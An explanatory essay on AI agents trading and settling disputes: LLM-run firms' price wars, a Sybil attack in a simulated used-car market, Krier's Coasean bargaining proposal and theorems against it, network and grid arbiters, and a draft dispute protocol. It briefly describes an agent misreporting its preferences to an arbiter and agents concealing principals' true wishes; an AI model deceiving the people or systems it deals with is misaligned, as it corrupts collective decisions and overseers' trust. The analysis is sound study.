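Five firms, each run by a language model, sold the same good to 50 simulated consumers for 365 days. Each firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. About 30 consumers arrived each day, compared the prices of one, three or five firms, and bought from the cheapest.

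Suppose customers can see all five prices and each buys one unit. A firm that undercuts the others at $1.10 gets all 30 customers and earns 30 × 0.10 − 2 = $1 for the day. Its rivals sell nothing and lose their overheads, so each has a reason to go lower. But if one of them cuts to $1.05, it wins every customer and still loses 50 cents.

With three visible prices, 87% of firms running on Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those running on GPT-5.4 went bankrupt. The low prices did not last, and the surviving firms ended up charging customers more than three times the cost of the good. Firms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled on a workable price, and none went bankrupt.

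Karten and colleagues tried telling some firms to hold their price above cost whatever the others did. This worked well when customers saw only one price, but when they saw all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt even if every firm had the instruction. That is a problem because comparing more prices is one of the main things shopping agents are for. Training worked better. After the researchers trained a small model to keep the market stable, 68% of its untrained competitors survived, up from none. However, real firms that adopted such a policy together would risk looking like a cartel.

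### One seller behind nine names

The other failure in Agent Bazaar involved a used-car market in which twelve seller accounts offered cars to twelve buyers. A single dishonest principal controlled three, six or nine of the seller accounts. It advertised poor cars as good ones and wrote the listings in different styles so that they seemed to come from different people. Computer scientists call one party posing as many a Sybil attack.

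Buyers rated each seller after a purchase, which should have exposed the fraud. But when an account's rating fell below 0.3, the principal closed it and opened another, which started at 0.8. A buyer could avoid these accounts by requiring a rating of at least 0.9, but would also turn away every honest newcomer.

The dishonest principal took only 10% to 17% of revenue with nine of the twelve accounts, depending on the buyers' model. The greater harm may have been lost honest trade, since buyers made about ten bids per round when there were three fake sellers and about six when there were nine. Telling buyers to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's rating cut the dishonest principal's share of revenue by about 30% when there were six fakes. Additional training raised a small model's rate of spotting fakes from 88% to 92%.

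Both remedies make buyers more suspicious but do not remove the fresh accounts. Karten and colleagues did not test the more obvious remedy, a marketplace that ties every account to a verified principal. A seller's bad rating would then carry over to its next account, and buyers would have less reason to suspect newcomers.

### What free negotiation was missing

In each of these markets, agents negotiating freely had to know more about one another than they could find out. Ruth's agent needed to know that Lena existed and wanted a tent. An exchange with prices removed that need, and a matching program could too if everyone told it what they wanted. With the mediator, an agent no longer had to judge whether a stranger would deliver. Similarly, an agent shouldn't have to investigate a seller's past itself if identities are verified.

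None of these can replace the others. Ng and Shen's mediator would still deliver a bad car, because it checks that goods change hands, not whether the description was true. Verified identity would not have saved Karten and colleagues' five firms, which were honest about who they were and had money and a working market. The firms needed some limit on the price war, and Karten and colleagues' experiments did not identify one that worked when customers could see every price.

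The largest of these markets had 400 agents, so their success rates are a poor guide to a market of millions. The number of connections in a hub can be predicted more reliably, because an agent that deals only with one exchange has the same number of connections however many others join. But a hub gives a great deal of power to whoever runs it and writes its rules. It also works best for goods that one person can hand to another, such as bicycles and guitars. It would be much less useful for bargaining over air pollution, where a deal between two parties affects everyone who breathes the air.

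## The proposal that agents bargain over everything, and the theorem against it

A factory's smoke reaches people who never did business with it. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the deal. Governments usually respond with a rule, such as an emissions limit or a ban on early-morning leaf blowing. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could settle many of these conflicts by negotiation instead. Krier leads the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

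Krier observes that disputes over noise, parks and emissions end up with regulators because the people affected cannot cheaply find one another, state their terms and commit to a deal. The regulator must then write one rule for everybody without knowing how much each person minds. Krier expects AI agents to find the parties, negotiate and enforce the deals for almost nothing, so that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. He concludes that people could settle many such conflicts themselves, at prices that reflect how much they care.

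Much of this is plausible, since bargaining among thousands of people is too expensive today and agents do make it cheaper. But the conclusion is weak because a bargain can fail even when talking is free. Two economists proved in 1990 that, under fairly mild conditions, bargaining in large groups does fail this way when every member has to agree.

### What Coase argued in 1960

Krier's title refers to the economist Ronald Coase. In his 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost", Coase discussed a rancher whose cattle stray into a neighbour's field and eat the crops. Suppose one more steer would earn the rancher $50 and destroy $30 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he pays $30 and keeps the steer. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer would pay up to $30 to be rid of the steer, which is too little to persuade the rancher, so he keeps it in this case too.

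If the steer would earn only $20, the rancher ends up without it in both cases. A rancher who had to pay for the damage wouldn't want it, and the farmer could offer a rancher who didn't have to pay $25 to give it up. The law determines who pays whom, but either way the bargain leads to whichever use of the land is worth more. This result, now called the Coase theorem, requires clear legal rights and costless bargaining. Coase treated costless bargaining as a benchmark, and much of his article is about how the law should work when bargaining is expensive.

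### From two neighbours to ten thousand

Krier wants to bring reality closer to the benchmark. Suppose Lena's child has asthma. Her agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter her street, and a delivery company's agent works out whether to pay Lena and her neighbours or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to clear the road.

Larger conflicts would work similarly. A developer who wants to put up an ugly building would have to find a price that every homeowner accepts. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price.

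Residents would give their agents a very broad mandate and play almost no part in individual deals, with hardly any human sign-off. Each agent would learn its principal's wishes through conversation and experience, then handle huge numbers of tiny transactions in the background. This is untested at anything like this size, since the largest market described above had 400 agents, which dealt with one another in pairs.

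Krier recognizes that one homeowner could hold up the deal for everyone by demanding an absurd sum. He suggests a bargaining club in which homeowners privately enter the least they would accept, and software combines their figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. He argues that members would do best to be honest, because an inflated figure might prevent the deal and wouldn't raise the member's own payment, since everyone gets the same price.

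### What stays with the state, and who can afford to bargain

Krier does not expect agents to replace the state. He would rely on automated escrow and reputation for small debts, but if a delivery company refuses to pay a fee its agent agreed to, a court has to enforce the agreement. The state would also keep defining property rights, contract law and crimes. It would forbid some actions at any price, because Krier does not regard somebody who intends to release a pathogen, for example, as a market participant to bargain with.

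Agents cannot settle who should pay whom, either. The truck operators have to pay Lena if she has a right to clean air, but if they have a right to the road, she has to pay them to stay away, and she may not have the money. Krier acknowledges that who holds the rights at the start can therefore affect the outcome as well as the distribution of wealth. A poor farmer might accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs cash now. People also tend to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier would start from the rights that existing law recognises and leave changes to democratic politics.

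For people who cannot afford an agent, he suggests a basic public service, like public defenders, or vouchers for computing power. He would also settle some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal vote. These measures would let Lena take part in the bargaining, but vouchers for computing power would not give her more money to bid with.

A basic agent may also bargain less well. Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's, but Anthropic employees got worse prices when a smaller model bargained for them. In comments the Cosmos Institute published with the essay, one reader worries that contracts for everything would favour whoever has the best agent. Another notes that much of this pricing is already possible and that people hate it.

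### Why a town may not get the park it wants

A small example shows why a worthwhile deal can fail even if all these problems are solved. A town of n residents is considering a park that costs 30 cents a day per resident. The park is worth $1 a day to some residents and nothing to others. Each resident is equally likely to be in either group, independently of everyone else, and only they know which. With 100 residents, the park costs $30 a day and is worth about $50, so the town should almost certainly build it. As in Krier's plan for the developer, nobody has to accept a deal that leaves them worse off.

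Ruth has no interest in parks, and because she can veto any deal that hurts her, she pays nothing. Omar would enjoy the park every day, but he can pretend to be like Ruth, pay nothing, and still get the park if the town builds it. He loses by pretending only when his answer would have decided whether the park is built. If the chance of that is d, no one can get Omar to pay more than d × $1 on average.

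About half the residents are like Omar, so the town collects at most d/2 per resident. Let F be the chance that the town builds the park. The average cost is then 0.3 × F per resident, and since the contributions have to cover it,

0.3 × F ≤ d / 2, which means F ≤ d / 0.6.

It remains to find out how large d can be. Omar's answer decides the matter most often under a simple majority rule, because the other residents are more likely to split evenly than in any other particular way. The chance of an even split is about 0.8/√n. Dividing by 0.6 gives

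F ≤ 1.33 / √n, approximately.

Ten residents would therefore build the park at most about 41% of the time, 100 residents at most 13%, and 10,000 residents at most 1.3%. On average, 100 residents would contribute at most about $4 a day towards a park that costs $30. With 10,000 residents, contributions would rise to at most about $40 and the cost to $3,000. The cost grows in proportion to the population, but the most that residents can be induced to pay grows only with the square root of the population.

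For larger towns, even these ceilings are too high. They assume that Omar is decisive as often as he would be under majority rule, but under that rule the town would build the park about half the time and could not pay for it. The best rule for 100 residents is roughly to build only if at least 64 say yes, and to split the bill among those who do. That gives Omar just enough reason to be honest. But usually only about 50 residents want the park, so the town would reach 64 about 0.3% of the time. With 10,000 residents, the threshold is around 6,500, and the town would practically never reach it.

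Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved the general result for a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose. If these values are independent, then under very mild conditions the chance that the group reaches an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people grows. They also give an example where this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer.

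The factory's emissions pose the same problem in reverse. Suppose the extra emissions would earn the factory 70 cents a day per resident, and would harm each resident by either $1 or nothing, again with equal chance. The average harm is 50 cents, so the factory could compensate the residents and still profit. But every unharmed resident can claim to lose $1. The calculation is the same as for the park, so Krier's 10,000 residents would reach this deal at most 1.3% of the time.

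His bargaining club does not solve this problem. As he says, a member who inflates their figure may prevent the deal, but in a club of 10,000 the average member's chance of being decisive is at most 0.8%. If the club offers everyone one fixed price and lets any member block the deal by refusing, members have no reason to lie. But a deal at any price below $1 then requires all 10,000 members to be unharmed, and even with ten members the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

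### Why cheaper communication does not help

This calculation is the same however easy it is for the residents to communicate. They could exchange a billion messages, hold auctions or negotiate for a year, but under any procedure Omar could have acted as Ruth did.

Krier's agents would know their principals' wishes in great detail, but the town would not necessarily learn them. Omar's agent may know that he loves parks, but if it is loyal to him and clever, it won't admit this. The better agents become at serving one person, the less reason the town has to expect an honest answer that costs that person money.

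The theorem leaves a lot of room for bargaining. It doesn't apply to Ruth's bicycle, because she and Omar can trade without the rest of the town. A dispute between two airline passengers over nuts, another of Krier's examples, involves few enough people that each one's answer often affects the outcome. A park with a gate can charge 70 cents for entry, which half the residents will pay. That brings in 35 cents per resident, enough to cover the cost. The difficulty is with things like clean air, because people who don't pay can't be kept from using them.

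How the cost grows with the population also matters. If the park cost $3 a day however many people lived in the town, 100 residents could pay for it. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) studied groups that succeed when a certain fraction of their members do something costly. As the groups grow, the chance of success approaches one or zero, depending on how fast the required fraction falls. Even when it approaches zero, they find that good organisation can bring substantial gains to a group of finite size. Agents could be useful in those cases.

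### Giving up the veto

The town can solve its problem by making everyone pay. It builds the park and charges each resident 30 cents if at least 30% vote yes. Omar votes yes because he gains 70 cents, Ruth votes no because she loses 30, and neither has a reason to lie. A town of 10,000 will almost always build the park, but about half of the residents will pay for something worth nothing to them.

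The same solution is harder to accept in the factory case. Suppose the residents vote, and the factory pays each of them 60 cents if it wins. The unharmed residents each gain 60 cents and Lena loses 40. The total gains exceed the losses, but Lena is the mother of the child with asthma, whom Krier's system was supposed to protect.

Under Krier's own remedies for stubborn homeowners, people who repeatedly name extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a fee that rises with the price they claim. A coalition that blocks a project would have to reimburse everyone else for their losses. These charges would probably discourage bluffing, but they would also fall on people whose high price is honest. Krier says that membership of the clubs can be voluntary, but somebody who has to pay for refusing a deal no longer has a full veto. A system with such charges is therefore closer to taxation than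 he suggests.

But people might agree to such charges in advance. Suppose the town's agents bundle 1,000 projects like the park. A typical resident will want about 500 of them, so the bundle is worth $500 a day to that resident, who pays $300. Almost everyone should be willing to sign if they do so before they know which projects they will want, much as parties to a contract agree on an arbitrator in advance. But the bundle would be a bad deal for someone who loses every time, as Lena might if the projects were all factories.

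### Proving what people want

Agents might also be able to prove what their principals want. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Lena's agent could use one to show that a doctor has diagnosed asthma in her household, without giving the factory her medical records. If only harmed residents can produce such a proof, the factory can pay them $1 each and the rest nothing. This costs an average of about 50 cents per resident, less than the 70 cents the factory earns.

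This would be much less useful for the park, because Ruth would need to prove that she doesn't care about parks, which no doctor can certify. The town could check how often people visit other parks, but Omar might then stay away from them for a few months to save money.

Hadfield and Koh discuss the related possibility that agents may be able to read each other's source code before they commit to anything. In theory, this can sustain cooperation between two strangers who meet only once and would otherwise each do better by cheating. Omar's agent could show the town that it is programmed to report his wishes truthfully. But a truthful agent can only report what it knows. If Omar falsely told it that he hates parks, it would pass on the lie, and its code would show the town only that it reports what he tells it.

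### People who never join the negotiation

Besides private wishes, voluntary participation is another obstacle. Dixit and Olson (1997) pointed out in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that if bargaining is voluntary, people first have to decide whether to take part.

Suppose ten neighbours each value a playground at $1 a day, and all of them know this. The playground costs $3.50 a day. Any four who turn up to a meeting would build it and pay 87.5 cents each, gaining 12.5 cents. The six who stayed at home would gain the full dollar. If exactly four turn up, none of them wants to leave, because the playground would then not be built. But everyone would rather be one of the six, and nothing determines which four turn up. If the neighbours decide independently and each turns up with the same probability, turning up and staying at home are equally attractive when that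 probability is about 10%. Four or more then turn up only about 1% of the time.

In their own model, Dixit and Olson found outcomes that ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. Even very small transaction costs could undermine the efficient outcome, which is a problem for the proposal because it makes those costs small but not zero. Dixit and Olson restored efficiency with a form of coercion, like the town's compulsory charge. In Paltseva and Ellingsen's later model, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, two parties always reach an efficient contract, but larger groups may fail to because some people stay out to benefit from what the others agree. Coase's example of a farmer and a rancher may therefore not show how bargaining would work in a town.

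Outcomes are probably somewhat better in practice than in theory. In laboratory versions of the game, people came closer to full efficiency than Dixit and Olson predicted, although talking beforehand did little to help.

Agents have an advantage with this problem. They could draw lots to choose the four, or sign a contract that takes effect only if all ten neighbours join. Such a contract works only if the other nine would abandon the playground when one refuses, even though they would still benefit from building it without that person. People struggle to make such a threat believable, but software can be built so that it cannot back down. But this doesn't help when wishes are private. If one of the ten truly has no use for a playground, a contract that needs all ten to pay will fail.

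### More guarded accounts

Economists who expect transaction costs to fall just as sharply are often less confident about the result. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, leaves the net effect on people's welfare as an open empirical question. It recalls that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making prices easy to compare, but those differences largely persisted. Sellers may likewise respond to shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare.

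Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to withhold information from sellers to get better prices, as Omar's agent does with the town. They are more hopeful about agents that help people work out and express complicated preferences. A matching procedure such as deferred acceptance needs each job seeker to rank the employers, and few people could rank thousands of them. An agent could produce the ranking from a description, in ordinary language, of what the job seeker wants. This seems a more modest and better-supported use of easy communication than Krier's, because under deferred acceptance the side that applies has no reason to lie about its ranking.

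Hadfield and Koh emphasise the legal groundwork more. Krier's courts can collect a clean-air fee only if they know who owes it, and Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents currently lack the registration and identity systems that make people and companies answerable. One option they discuss is to register each contracting agent to an identified person or organisation. They also warn that if many agents misread their principals in the same way, prices may no longer reflect what people want. In Krier's system, those prices would determine where trucks drive and what developers build.

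The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for some of the technology that Krier's proposal would need. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) uses his example of a delivery truck, with a pollution fee of two pence, far too little to justify a contract between humans. *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) puts the budget at £49.8 million for a programme intended to produce tools that let agents deal securely with strangers. One tool would let an agent bind itself verifiably to a future action, and another would prove that a lender had deleted a borrower's financial history after making its decision.

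These tools address broken promises more than hidden preferences. Game theory for AI agents was a core pillar of ARIA's research agenda in the first version, from November 2025, but not in the second, from February 2026, although ARIA still calls the topic fascinating. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a short project that ARIA did fund, on whether agents can design, negotiate and follow such rules themselves. That could help a town find the best available rule, but even under the best rule, a town of 100 residents who all keep their veto would build the park only 0.3% of the time.

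ARIA plans a more practical test in a physical arena due to open in early 2027. According to the programme page for *Scaling Trust*, AI agents there will run organisations in a small economy, trading, operating machines and selling real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA wants the finished tools to work without regular human intervention, and expects each agent to give its user a report the user can check. People would therefore mostly see deals after their agents had made them.

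## Software arbiters for shared capacity in phone networks and power grids

Control programs in a mobile phone network can conflict every few seconds, too often for a person to approve each settlement. Engineers are therefore building software arbiters, programs that settle each conflict by a rule people have approved in advance.

Much of this work concerns O-RAN (open radio access network), a design for the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. O-RAN lets a network operator combine control programs from different companies. One might save power while another moves phones off a busy base station. The fast programs react in 10 milliseconds to a second, and the slower ones take longer.

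Such programs can undo each other's work. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that is older than O-RAN. One program lowers a setting to move phones out of a crowded area, and another raises the same setting because phones are switching too early. The changes cancel out, so both programs try again. When a single company wrote both programs, it could resolve the conflict at the design stage. But companies that supply O-RAN programs don't design them together, and the operator generally can't see the code.

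### Two agents with opposed goals

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, reproduced the problem with real network software and a simulated radio link. Their network had one cell, the area that a base station serves, with 51 blocks of radio capacity. A service that needed short delays had a quota of 22 blocks, and one that needed a high data rate had 18. A power-saving cap limited the total to 48.

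A service agent added two blocks to a quota when that service missed its target. An energy agent lowered the cap by two blocks when the cell was using less than 72% of the cap. Both followed simple fixed rules, and neither had any information about the other. When the service agent claimed extra blocks to keep delays short, the energy agent treated the unused ones as waste and cut the cap. If the quotas then exceeded the cap, the network shrank them all in proportion, which increased delays and led the service agent to ask for more blocks.

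Slow feedback made this worse. Each agent acted every five seconds, but a change took about seven seconds to show up in its measurements. An agent could therefore repeat a change that had already worked and overshoot.

### How AURA decides

With AURA, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's arbiter, agents can only propose changes. Each proposal must pass three checks before it reaches the network.

1. **Feasibility.** After the change, the quotas must fit under the cap, and the cap must fit within the cell's 51 blocks. The quotas start at 22 + 18 = 40, so the energy agent could lower the cap to 40 but not to 38. The delay-sensitive service also keeps a guaranteed minimum.
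2. **Waiting time.** At least eight seconds must have passed since the last change to the same setting. By then, the agents' measurements include the effect of that change.
3. **Minimum size.** The change must be at least one block, which stops agents from making endless tiny adjustments.

If proposals conflict, short delays take priority, then the data rate, then saving power. AURA reports to an agent which check its proposal failed, and the agent can try again later. It never examines how an agent reached its decision. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sketch a proof that under these rules the changes eventually stop at settings that respect every limit, though they may not be the best ones.

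### What the test showed

In tests reported in September 2026, each set-up ran five times for six minutes, with two surges in demand per run. After the first 40 seconds, the delay-sensitive service's quota swung by an average of 10.4 blocks without AURA and 1.4 with it. AURA also reduced the swing in the cap from 8.4 blocks to 0.4.

AURA rejected 548 proposals, 537 because they were infeasible and 11 because of the waiting time. The minimum size caused no rejections because the agents always moved in steps of two blocks. The test is therefore mainly evidence about the feasibility rule.

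It is less clear how much of the swinging came from the conflict. The quota swung by 19.0 blocks when the service agent ran alone, more than when both agents were active. The cap's movement is better evidence of conflict, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang never ran the energy agent alone, so the cap might have moved a lot even without the service agent. The effect also weakened over time. From the second surge onwards, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs without AURA.

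The arbiter also had a cost, which shows in how often each service missed its target:

| Set-up | Delay target missed | Data-rate target missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas, no agents | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Service agent alone | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with AURA | 92.9% | 0.3% |

AURA almost eliminated the harm to the data service. But the delay-sensitive service, which has the highest priority, did worse than in any other set-up, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang admit. (It missed its target often in every set-up because the simulated radio was itself slow and erratic.)

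Part of the trouble may be that each proposal can change only one setting. Once quotas of 26 and 18 fill a cap of 44, the service agent cannot raise a quota and the energy agent cannot lower the cap. Neither agent can propose raising a quota and the cap together, though that would be feasible. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want to allow such joint proposals. That might not close the whole gap, because when they held the settings at 26, 18 and 44 with no agents running, the service missed its target only 87.0% of the time.

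Fixed quotas with no agents did about as well as AURA on data rate and better on delays. The arbiter made these two agents much safer to run together, but the test doesn't show that running them was worthwhile, except perhaps for the power saved by a lower cap.

AURA suits a larger population in some ways, because its checks take almost no time and each agent deals only with the arbiter. But the waiting time could become a bottleneck. If 100 agents each wanted to change the same setting once, they would need more than 13 minutes at about 8 seconds each. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang leave open how the number of conflicts would grow. Operators may eventually run hundreds of programs on one controller. Wadud and colleagues caution that even artificial tests with 50 programs don't show how well arbitration would work among real products from many companies.

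### Negotiation, mediation and a formula on a power grid

Decisions about generators and batteries can often wait long enough for language models to negotiate. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents a simulated local grid with two diesel generators, two batteries and some solar panels. The agents had to agree on settings for one hour when electricity from the main grid was expensive. The cost agent favored running the generators at full power and discharging the batteries, while the resilience agent favored saving the diesel and charging the batteries to keep reserves.

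Poudel and colleagues tried each of three methods 20 times. In bilateral negotiation, the agents exchanged offers directly. In structured mediation, a third agent collected their offers and proposed compromises. In the fixed procedure, a formula calculated a compromise after each round, and if the agents had not agreed after ten rounds, the formula's last result became the decision.

The formula is a weighted average that rewards flexibility. An agent's weight is the distance from its first offer to the latest compromise, divided by the distance from its current offer to that compromise. Suppose the cost agent wants to discharge a battery at 10 units, and the resilience agent wants to charge it at 10, written as −10. The first compromise is 0. If the cost agent moves to 5, its weight is 10 / 5 = 2. If the resilience agent moves only to −8, its weight is 10 / 8 = 1.25. The new compromise is

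(2 × 5 + 1.25 × (−8)) / (2 + 1.25) = 0.

The cost agent conceded more, but the compromise did not become less favorable to it. With several devices, the compromise can shift when agents concede more on one device than on another, which lets them trade diesel for battery power.

Poudel and colleagues scored each result from 0, the worst outcome for an agent, to 1, the best. Taking the midpoint of the opening offers would have given both agents 0.5.

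| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Structured mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |

All three methods beat the midpoint because the cost agent gave up most of the diesel, which mattered less to it, and kept some of the battery power. Bilateral negotiation was the most efficient, and on average both agents did better with it than with the fixed procedure. With the midpoint as the disagreement point, its Nash product is also the highest, at 0.17 × 0.10 = 0.017, compared with about 0.008 for the fixed procedure and about 0.001 for mediation.

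However, bilateral results varied most between trials, and Poudel and colleagues found them the least fair. They call an outcome fair if both agents fall equally far short of their best. More structure made the results more consistent and more equal, but less efficient. The fairness finding comes from the individual trials and does not show in the averages, where mediation has the widest gap between the agents.

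This ranking comes from one hour on one grid, and different instructions might change it. More agents might also change it, because the formula, like any hub, needs only one offer from each agent per round.

### What the operator approves

At AURA's rate of about 18 rejections a minute, a network of 1,000 similar cells would produce 18,000 a minute. An operator cannot sign off on each one, but it can decide what the arbiter must protect and whose requests come first. These decisions are like a mandate, except that they govern the arbiter and bind every agent that uses the network.

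*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labour in more detail. Its arbiter always stays within physical limits, such as a transmitter's maximum power, and enforces the operator's own rules, such as a minimum data rate for protected users. Agents can request further targets, but the operator ranks the firm ones, and no agent can change the ranking. If the targets can't all be met, the arbiter gets as close as possible to the highest-ranked ones before it moves on to the rest.

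In simulations with four agents and up to six cells, xTRUCE's median ruling took between 19 and 98 milliseconds, depending on network size. Wadud and colleagues cite a test in which language models took about nine seconds just to translate an instruction into a network policy. xTRUCE doesn't wait for language models. If its calculation runs late, it uses a simpler action that it has already checked against the limits, which happened 29% of the time with six cells.

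An operator also has to put the right promises into the rule. Xia and colleagues compared xTRUCE with a simpler program that enforced only the physical limits. The simpler program's actions were always physically possible, but in 65% to 92% of rounds at least one protected user got less than the promised data rate.

After ruling, xTRUCE reports which targets it cut, by how much, and which limits prevented it from meeting them. The operator can then change the priorities or, in exceptional cases, its own limits. The agents can use the reports too. Agents running on ChatGPT-5.6 missed their targets in 24% of rounds with these reports, compared with 79% when they learned only whether they had succeeded. For agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 29% and 82%.

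Verizon is moving towards AI agents that run its network while the company keeps control of their goals, outcomes and guardrails, according to Blackman (2026) in *Where the agentic world kicks in*. *Agoran* (2025) proposes a marketplace for network capacity in which people state their goals at the start and agents carry out every later step.

Approving a rule is useful only if the operator has a good idea of what it will do. Wadud and colleagues reviewed 106 papers and found little work on whether a network recovers after a ruling, and no shared benchmark for comparing arbiters. They also cite a simulation of five cells in which a program that misreported its preferences reduced overall performance by 10%. An arbiter that relies on such reports can be misled by false ones, as can the town that asks Omar what a park is worth to him.

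### Conflicts that a fixed rule can settle

A fixed rule suits the phone network unusually well because radio blocks are easy to count and the arbiter can correct a bad setting within seconds. Both of Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's agents also worked for the same operator, so nobody had a grievance if the energy agent kept losing. If the agents represented different customers, the priority order would determine whose service suffers when capacity runs short, and the customers would want a say in it.

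Even with a single operator, measurements alone can't settle every conflict. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) finds that the best ruling in a conflict between an energy-saving program and one that improves coverage depends strongly on how much the operator values energy efficiency. The paper treats this as a reason for adaptive arbitration, but the operator still has to state its preference.

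Fairness is even harder. Suppose the cost agent's shortfall means higher bills, and the resilience agent's means less backup power for a hospital. A program could easily make the two shortfalls equal on Poudel and colleagues' scale, but few people would call that fair without asking how bad each loss is. They might disagree about that, and a formula would only apply the view of whoever chose the scale. Similarly, a fixed rule can't easily settle whether work meets a loosely worded specification, because someone first has to decide what the words require.

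## A draft protocol for disputes between agents, and a test of AI panels

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP) is one company's proposal for settling disputes over deals between AI agents. It is not an adopted standard. B. Stone of SwarmSync.AI sent it as an independent submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. IETF drafts lapse after six months, so the September 2026 version, Stone's *ADRP* (2026), expires in March 2027.

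Stone credits the design largely to a brainstorming session among nine AI agents. The protocol covers only deals between businesses in the United States. Stone wants a 90-day trial before general release, but the draft reports no results from one, so the protocol's fees and deadlines are untested with any number of agents.

### Proof that an agent acted

Suppose Ruth now runs a bicycle shop. Her agent hires Omar's translation business, through his agent, to translate a repair manual into Spanish for $800. The software keeps a signed log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone can detect a later change. The log can prove that Omar's agent delivered a 40-page file on Tuesday, but not that a Spanish-speaking mechanic could use it to fix a brake.

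ADRP is built on this distinction. Stone argues that earlier systems for trade between agents assumed an agent had fulfilled the contract if there was proof that it had acted. Under ADRP, a program settles the disputes it can check, such as whether someone altered the log or an agent exceeded a clear limit. Arbitrators decide whether the work is good enough, what an ambiguous order meant, and whether work that follows the order literally is useful to the buyer.

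Ruth can leave less to the arbitrators by writing tests into her order, for example that the file must have 40 pages and include every part number. But the draft is unclear about who settles a dispute over a translation that passes every test and is still useless. One passage lets a program settle it, and another sends it to arbitrators.

It is also unclear how many orders would contain good tests. In Stone's brainstorming session, one AI agent guessed that a typical order has a 25% chance of containing enough of them, and another guessed 35% to 45%. Stone also writes that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online court with paid human jurors, depend on an unclear specification, but cites only Kleros's website for this figure.

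### From signed terms to a payment

Before their agents trade, Ruth and Omar each sign an arbitration mandate. It specifies the list of arbitrators, the governing law, the fees, and what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. Either can change these terms later, but only for new deals. A payment company holds Ruth's $800 in escrow.

If Ruth's agent notices that half the manual is still in English, it can raise a flag. The flag alerts Ruth but does not start a dispute, and for a deal of this size it lapses after 72 hours. Only Ruth, as the principal, can start a dispute, by making a binding filing, which carries a fee. ADRP does not require the principal to make the decision that ends the dispute.

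Both sides then submit evidence, up to 20 files. A random draw, which anyone can verify afterwards, picks the arbitrators from the list. Their ruling can release the money to Omar, refund Ruth or split it between them. The ruling overrides the delivery record without erasing it. Anyone with the files can run a program that derives the payment from the ruling.

That program can confirm that an authorised arbitrator signed the ruling, but not that the ruling is right. The published version checks only one arbitrator's signature and does not count the panel's votes.

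Stone illustrates the process with a $250 hotel booking. A business tells its agent to book a room in Portland, meaning Oregon, and the agent books one in Portland, Maine. An AI panel blames the vague order and returns $175 to the business, leaving $75 for the hotel's side. The business also gets back half of its $25 filing fee.

The result is odd because the hotel supplied the room the agent ordered and still lost 70% of the price. Under the usual rules of agency, the business might have had to bear the whole cost of its agent's mistake. The ruling could influence later cases, since ADRP requires arbitrators to cite earlier rulings on similar orders or explain why they differ.

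### An $800 dispute and a $1,200 dispute

ADRP sends disputes over deals worth more than $1,000 to human arbitrators. If the manual had cost $1,200, Ruth's complaint would have followed a different path:

| | $800 deal | $1,200 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Filing fee (10%) | $80 | $120 |
| Arbitrators | AI panel | Human panel, with optional legal review |
| Deadline for a ruling | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Arbitrators' pay (2%) | $16 | $24 |
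| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Fee for an appeal | $120 | $180 |

If Ruth wins the $800 dispute, she gets her fee back as well as the money. If she loses, she forfeits half the fee if she brought new evidence and all of it if the complaint was frivolous. Suppose she expects to forfeit the full $80 if she loses, and has a chance p of a full refund. Leaving aside her time and the arbitrators' pay, filing is worthwhile on average when

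800p > 80(1 − p), which means p > 1/11, or about 9%.

The fee would therefore deter hopeless complaints but few weak ones. The break-even chance is the same for the $1,200 deal, because the fee and the possible refund are both 50% higher.

The arbitrators' pay is harder to defend. If five people share the $24, each earns $4.80 for reading the evidence and judging a translation. Arbitrators may also receive forfeited fees, but even the full $120 would raise each person's pay to only $28.80. SwarmSync would probably struggle to find qualified people at that rate, let alone get them to rule within a day.

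The draft is also unclear about the size of the panel. It describes the panel as "3 of 5" and describes an appeal panel of five as an increase from three, but elsewhere it requires four of five arbitrators to agree before overriding a delivery record.

### Silence, delegates and missed deadlines

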